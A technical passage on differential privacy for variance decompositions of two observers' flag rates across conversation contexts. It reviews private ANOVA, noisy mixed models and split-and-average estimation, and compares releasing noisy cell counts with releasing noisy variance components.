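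## Computing the decomposition before release, and what it costs

An outside analyst working from a published table has to correct for noise, minimum sizes and clusters. The company has every verdict, so it could fit the decomposition itself and publish only the variance components, with noise added to each. Rare contexts would then count towards the context variance without being named. Statisticians have built tools for parts of this, mostly for medical and genetic data, but none of those described below handles two observers crossed with many contexts.

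### Private analysis of variance

Campbell, Bray and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private ANOVA Testing*, gave the first private version of one-way analysis of variance, the standard test of whether several groups share the same mean. Applied to observer A's verdicts, it would test whether A's flagging rate differs between contexts. For N records in k groups, the test compares two sums of squares:

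SSA = sum over groups of (group size) × (group mean − overall mean)²

SSE = sum over records of (value − group mean)²

F = [SSA/(k − 1)] / [SSE/(N − k)]

F is close to 1 if all groups have the same mean, and larger if they don't.

Campbell and colleagues scale every value to lie between 0 and 1, then calculate how much one record can change each sum. In the worst case, a record changes its value and switches groups. Its own term in SSE changes by at most 1. The means of the group it leaves and the group it joins also shift, which changes the sum of the other terms by at most 3 in each group. SSE therefore has a sensitivity of at most 7. A similar argument gives just over 9 for SSA. The algorithm uses half the privacy budget for each sum, adds Laplace noise and takes the ratio.

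The noise makes extreme values of F more common, so an analyst can't use the standard tables to find the p-value of this noisy F. With 10,000 records in ten groups, an F that normally corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 has a true p-value of 0.13 at ε = 1 and 0.41 at ε = 0.1. Campbell and colleagues instead simulate the noisy F many times for groups with equal means and compare the F from the real data with the simulated values.

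The method was tested on three groups with means of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Without noise, 100 records were enough to detect the difference consistently. The test needed 5,000 to 10,000 records at ε = 1 and nearly a million at ε = 0.01.

Swanberg, Ritz and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Differentially Private Analysis of Variance*, cut this cost by replacing the squares with absolute values:

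SA = sum over groups of (group size) × |group mean − overall mean|

SE = sum over records of |value − group mean|

Using absolute deviations instead of squared ones helps in two ways. First, the sensitivities fall to 4 for SA and 3 for SE. When a deviation changes from a to a + b, its absolute value changes by at most b, but its square changes by 2ab + b², which can be about twice as much. Second, the sums are larger, because squaring would shrink deviations between 0 and 1.

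Suppose each of the three groups has 100 records, and the means of the two outer groups lie 0.15 from the overall mean. Then SSA is 200 × 0.0225 = 4.5, and SA is 200 × 0.15 = 30. At ε = 1, the 2017 algorithm adds noise with a scale of 18 to SSA, which is four times SSA. Swanberg and colleagues found that the test works best when about 70% of the privacy budget goes to SA. The noise scale is then 5.7, about a fifth of SA.

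The new test needed 350 records instead of 5,300 to detect the difference 90% of the time at ε = 1. Swanberg and colleagues also tried other exponents, and 1 worked best, although squaring is still slightly more powerful without noise.

Both papers test for differences and don't estimate variance components. However, the 2017 algorithm also releases the noisy SSA and SSE, and an analyst can compute a component from them. With n records in every group,

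context variance = [SSA/(k − 1) − SSE/(N − k)] / n

This estimate would be poor. For 50 contexts of 200 conversations at ε = 1, the noise in SSA alone gives it a standard deviation of 26 squared points, which is larger than the context variance of 25 in the earlier worked example.

The absolute deviations have no such formula, because they don't add up as variances do. Suppose two independent, normally distributed effects have standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The variance of their sum is 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5 points. The average absolute deviations of the two effects are 2.4 and 3.2 points, which add up to 5.6, but the average absolute deviation of their sum is only 4.0. The change that improved the test therefore makes it less suitable for a decomposition.

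### Later work on private tests

Later researchers mostly improved the tests. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) replaces the values with their ranks and reports much higher power than Swanberg and colleagues' test, even for normally distributed data. Ranks would probably help less with yes-or-no verdicts, which produce only two distinct ranks. *Hypothesis Testing for Differentially Private Linear Regression* (Alabi and Vadhan, 2022) extends private F-tests to linear regression. The power of its tests approaches that of ordinary tests as the sample or the privacy budget grows.

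*The Test of Tests* (Kazan, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for making any existing test private, including a test for interaction. The method splits the data into groups, runs the ordinary test in each, and counts the significant results. Each record is in only one group, so it can change the count by at most 1. The method then adds noise to the count and checks whether the noisy count is higher than chance would explain. At ε = 1 this takes at most five or six times as much data as the ordinary test, and at ε = 0.1 about 44 to 52 times as much.

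In the running example, suppose an analyst wants to know whether A and B disagree more in emotional support than in legal advice. An ordinary test of the 6-point contrast reaches 80% power with about 800 conversations per cell, so the private version of the test could need up to 4,000. Testing the contrast from the four flag counts, published with noise at ε = 1, would need fewer than 900.

*Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (2022) expects the opposite for the overall ANOVA test, doubting that noisy tables would beat the rank-based tests. But it notes that researchers usually go on to ask which groups differ, and one overall test can't answer that.

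*Towards Robust Federated Analytics via Differentially Private Measurements of Statistical Heterogeneity* (2024) comes closer to estimation. It privately estimates I², a measure from meta-analysis that gives the percentage of variation between groups beyond what chance would produce. However, I² depends on the sample size. For A's rates of 4%, 9% and 17%, it would be about 98% with 1,000 conversations per context and 80% with 100, even though the differences between contexts are the same.

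### Adding noise to a mixed model

Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, start with the kind of model that Limpoco and colleagues fitted from summaries. Each hospital sends its summaries once, and a central analyst uses them to estimate the regression coefficients, the variance between hospitals (τ²) and the variance within them (σ²).

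Exact summaries can expose patients' records. One clinic in the data had three patients, and its summary matrix covered test result, sex and whether the patient had used a drive-through. The numbers fit only one set of records, in which exactly one woman and no man tested positive. A table of joint verdicts for a very small context could expose someone in the same way.

In the private method, each site computes two matrices:

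1. S contains sums of squares and products over individual records, such as the number of positive tests among men.
2. T contains products of totals, such as the number of positive tests multiplied by the number of men.

The site adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to every entry and sends both matrices. The analyst then uses them in the usual likelihood as if they were exact. With enough sites, the noise averages out because S and T enter the log-likelihood linearly. Hanada and colleagues prove that the estimates, including those of τ² and σ², approach the true values as the number of sites grows.

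Hanada and colleagues simulated 20 to 200 sites, about 80% of which had only 2 to 10 records. Their main check on uncertainty divided the average estimated standard error of a coefficient by the actual spread of its estimates over 10,000 runs, so a ratio of 1 is correct. They label their settings by a baseline value ε₀, but with six covariates the actual privacy budget is 12 times as large.

| Sites | ε = 48 | ε = 96 | ε = 144 | ε = 192 |
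|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,349 | 1,206 | 308 | 49 |
| 50 | 1,556 | 298 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1,095 | 33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 409 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 50 sites, the standard errors became usable only at a privacy budget of 192, which offers almost no formal protection. The largest ratios probably come from a few runs in which the noise left a matrix almost impossible to invert. Adding noise to only three sensitive covariates worked much better. With 200 sites, the ratio at the lowest budget in the table fell from 409 to 1.36.

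The method did better on real coronavirus tests from 88 clinics. At the strictest setting, ε₀ = 4, the coefficients moved by less than 0.05 in total and the standard errors grew by at most half.

Even these budgets may be understated. Hanada and colleagues set the noise from the sensitivity of S, which is at most 12 with six yes-or-no covariates. But T contains squared totals, and one record that lowers a total from 100 to 99 lowers its square by 199. The noise added to T therefore appears too small for the stated guarantee. A site could avoid the problem by sending noisy totals, which the analyst would square before subtracting the known noise variance.

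The bigger gap for a variance decomposition is that the simulations measured the coefficients and their standard errors, but not the accuracy of τ² or σ². Limpoco and colleagues recommend restricted maximum likelihood (REML), because ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances in small samples. Hanada and colleagues had to give up REML because one of its terms becomes unstable when the summaries are noisy. With 50 contexts, ordinary maximum likelihood would understate the variance between them by only about 2%, but with the three contexts of the running example, it would reduce the estimated variance of A's rates from 43 squared points to 29.

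The model also has only one random effect. If contexts replace hospitals and the observer is a covariate, the observer's coefficient gives the gap between A and B, and τ² gives the context variance. The model has no separate term for the interaction, which ends up mostly in σ², together with the differences between individual conversations.

### Split, estimate and average

Geneticists face a similar problem when they estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Simmons, Sahinalp and Berger (2016), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving GWAS in Heterogenous Human Populations*, describe a simple private method based on earlier work:

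1. Divide the participants into K groups of equal size.
2. Estimate heritability in each group with ordinary software.
3. Average the K estimates.
4. Add Laplace noise with scale 1/(Kε), and move the result to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Each person belongs to one group and can change that group's heritability estimate by at most 1, since heritability lies between 0 and 1. The average across the K groups can therefore change by at most 1/K. This bound holds however complicated the software is, so nobody has to derive a sensitivity for the mixed model itself.

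To estimate the two variances as well as their ratio, Simmons and colleagues need an upper limit for the non-genetic variance. They use a private estimate of the total variance as that limit, then split, estimate and average again. The procedure uses 3ε in total. They didn't test it, because their experiments took the variances from software without privacy protection. Their privacy guarantee covers only disease status and treats the genetic data as fixed.

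A company could use the same method for context variance as a share of context plus interaction variance, which was 0.79 in the running example. With ten groups and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. More groups would reduce the noise but make each group's estimate less accurate. If the company has 50 contexts of 200 conversations each, each of the ten groups gets only 20 conversations per context. For an interaction variance of 6 squared points, each group's estimate of that variance would then have a standard error of about 10, and roughly a quarter of the groups would produce a negative estimate. Setting those estimates to zero biases the share upward, and averaging across groups doesn't remove the bias.

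### Why variance components leak

Publishing the components without noise can reveal a verdict on a single conversation, even though each component is computed from thousands. Suppose A read 1,000 conversations in each of the three contexts, and someone knows all of A's verdicts except one in emotional support. If A flagged that conversation, the rates are 4%, 9% and 17%, and their variance is 43.0 squared points. If not, the emotional support rate is 16.9% and the variance is 42.3. That person could work out the missing verdict from the exact variance.

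Das and Drechsler encountered this problem with the Fay–Herriot model, which moves noisy rates towards a common mean. They show that publishing one random draw from the model's distribution for each area gives a formal privacy guarantee without added noise, but only if the variance components are fixed in advance. In practice, agencies estimate them from the same confidential data. Das and Drechsler discuss three responses.

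An agency could calculate the additional leakage, but this would require a simulation that uses the data at every step, and Das and Drechsler expect the leakage to grow substantially. The agency could instead estimate the components privately and add the privacy budget for those estimates to the total. The draws would then no longer provide privacy without using any budget, and researchers would have to learn how to make the private estimates.

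The last option is to declare the components invariant, meaning that the guarantee compares only datasets with the same estimated components. Das and Drechsler did this in their applications to poverty and smoking rates. They suggest that little may leak in practice, but leave open whether enough datasets remain for the guarantee to mean much. In the example above, the two possible datasets have different variances, so the guarantee wouldn't protect the missing verdict.

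For a company that wants to publish the components themselves, only private estimation gives a guarantee that covers every verdict.

### A hundred noisy cells or three noisy components

Suppose A and B both read the same 200 conversations in each of 50 contexts. The context sizes are public, and the company protects both verdicts on any one conversation. It can publish 100 noisy flag counts, or compute three quantities and add noise to those:

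- the covariance of A's and B's rates across contexts, which estimates the context variance
- half the variance of the gap between A and B across contexts, which estimates the interaction after subtracting sampling error
- the gap between A's and B's overall rates, from which the analyst can calculate the observer variance

The 100 counts have a sensitivity of 2, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 2/ε.

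Changing one conversation's verdicts moves one of A's rates and one of B's by at most 1/200. The covariance changes most when both observers flag everything in that conversation's context and nothing in the others. It then changes by about 2/(200 × 50) = 0.0002, or 2 squared points. In similar worst cases, the interaction changes by 4 squared points and the overall gap by 0.02 points. The company allocates a third of the budget to each of the three quantities.

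The table compares the standard errors, including ordinary sampling error, for an average flagging rate of 10%.

| Quantity | True value | Cells, ε = 1 | Components, ε = 1 | Cells, ε = 0.2 | Components, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context variance (squared points) | 25 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 13 | 43 |
| Interaction variance (squared points) | 6 | 2.5 | 17 | 15 | 85 |
| Gap between observers (points) | 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

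Releasing the cells gives better estimates of both variances, even though the company adds noise to 100 numbers instead of three. The noise added to a component has to cover a worst case where one context has a rate of 100% and all the others 0%, which is nothing like the real data. The noise in the cells is modest at this context size, and the analyst can subtract its known variance. Only the gap between the observers is more precise when the company releases it directly, because it is a simple average over all 10,000 conversations.

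The company can reduce the noise in the components by counting any rate above 30% as 30%. At ε = 1, the standard errors then fall to 6.7 for context and 5.5 for interaction. But the cap removes part of the variance if some rare contexts have rates above 30%.

Direct release works better when there are many small contexts, because the noise in a cell's rate grows as the context shrinks, while the noise in a directly released component depends only on the total number of conversations. If the same 10,000 conversations fall into 1,000 contexts of 10, the standard error of the context variance at ε = 1 is about 29 squared points when estimated from the cells and 9 when released directly. These figures leave out the sampling error that A and B share because they read the same conversations. That error would be large in such small contexts. The company could subtract it using the raw verdicts,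 but outside analysts would need joint verdicts.

This calculation also requires contexts that don't depend on the conversation being changed. If the company forms contexts by clustering the data, changing one conversation can move the cluster boundaries and reassign other conversations, so the sensitivities above no longer hold.

Readers would also learn much less from three components alone. The components would be the same whether the observers disagreed most in emotional support or in coding help, so nobody would know which conversations to examine. Analysts couldn't drop a context with a faulty question, merge two contexts or repeat the analysis in log-odds. They would also have to trust the company's program. Secure hardware like Google's could confirm which program ran, but a correct program can still produce misleading components from a badly worded question.

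A company could combine the approaches by publishing cells for the larger contexts and components for the many small ones. If each conversation belongs to only one group, and the list of small contexts is fixed in advance, each release can use the full privacy budget.

### A release that keeps the decomposition possible

The following release would let outsiders do the decomposition themselves. Most of its items use little or no additional privacy budget.

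| Item | Privacy or budget cost | The company's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| All observers judge the same conversations | No extra budget with joint tables; one more model run | Visible disagreement undermines its headline figures |
| Fixed list of contexts | None if the list doesn't come from private data | The list misses new kinds of use |
| Joint verdict table for each context | None beyond the budget for the counts | Some cells describe very few conversations |
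| Unclipped counts with the noise scale | None | Negative counts look like mistakes |
| Remainder cell | None if conversations are the protected unit | A large "other" row with a high rate invites speculation |
| Stated protected unit | None for the statement; much more noise if the unit is a user | Readers learn how weak the guarantee is |

A joint table halves the noise variance in A's rate compared with separate flag counts, and it also shows how often the observers agree. Adding or removing a conversation changes only one of a context's four joint counts, so the sensitivity is 1, compared with 2 for separate flag counts. The analyst gets A's total by adding two noisy joint counts, which gives it a noise variance of 4/ε², compared with 8/ε² for a separate count. The joint table remains less noisy for up to six observers, after which the analyst has to add too many cells.

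It disappears if the company treats context sizes as public and protects only the verdicts, as in the comparison above. Changing a verdict then moves a conversation between cells, which changes two counts, so the joint table has twice the noise variance of separate counts.

With 50 contexts, a remainder and two observers, the release has 204 counts. If the privacy guarantee is defined by adding or removing one conversation and ε = 1, the noise in observer A's rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for a context of 200 conversations, about half the ordinary sampling error. Both observers' rates include the count of conversations they both flagged, so the noise in that count adds about 0.5 squared percentage points to the covariance of the rates. An analyst who knows the noise scale can subtract this amount.

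A company that relies on minimum sizes instead of noise has a stronger reason to object to joint tables. In coding help, B flags only 20 of 1,000 conversations, so the number that B flags and A doesn't could easily fall below the minimum. The company could pool the joint table over several contexts, or publish the correlation between the observers' verdicts. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) treats this kind of correlation as the variance between the items divided by the total variance. For emotional support, where both observers flag 6% of conversations, the correlation is about 0.42. A single correlation for all contexts would hide any differences between them.

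When minimum sizes apply, the remainder must also combine at least two contexts, because otherwise it would be a single small context with a different label.

For ratings on a scale, the company also has to publish a noisy sum of squares so that analysts can estimate the variance within each context. *Differentially Private Multi-Site Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) gives the sensitivity of the sum of squares as B² for values up to B. If the rater estimates task times of up to 10 hours, the sum has a sensitivity of 10 and the sum of squares has a sensitivity of 100. Lowering the limit to 5 hours would cut the sensitivity of the sum of squares to 25, but any longer estimate would be recorded as 5 hours.

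A company can keep a fixed list of contexts current by running a separate exploratory clustering and adding common new topics to the next edition's list. The clustering needs its own privacy budget unless it uses public data. The old contexts should stay in the table so that analysts can compare editions.

The choice of protected unit has the largest effect on noise. Protecting users rather than individual conversations at ε = 1, with a cap of ten conversations per user, raises the noise in A's rate from 1 point to 10 in a context of 200 conversations. The company needs 2,000 conversations per context to bring it back to 1. Monthly releases add to each user's privacy loss, because the same person may appear every month. Over a year, twelve releases at ε = 1 would use a privacy budget of 12 per user.

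A more flexible treatment of heavy users might reduce this loss. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) allows users to differ in both how much data they contribute and what it looks like. With enough users, its private estimate of the overall average is nearly as precise as an ideal non-private estimate made with prior knowledge of how much users differ. But it estimates one average for the whole population, while a decomposition needs a separate rate for every context and observer.
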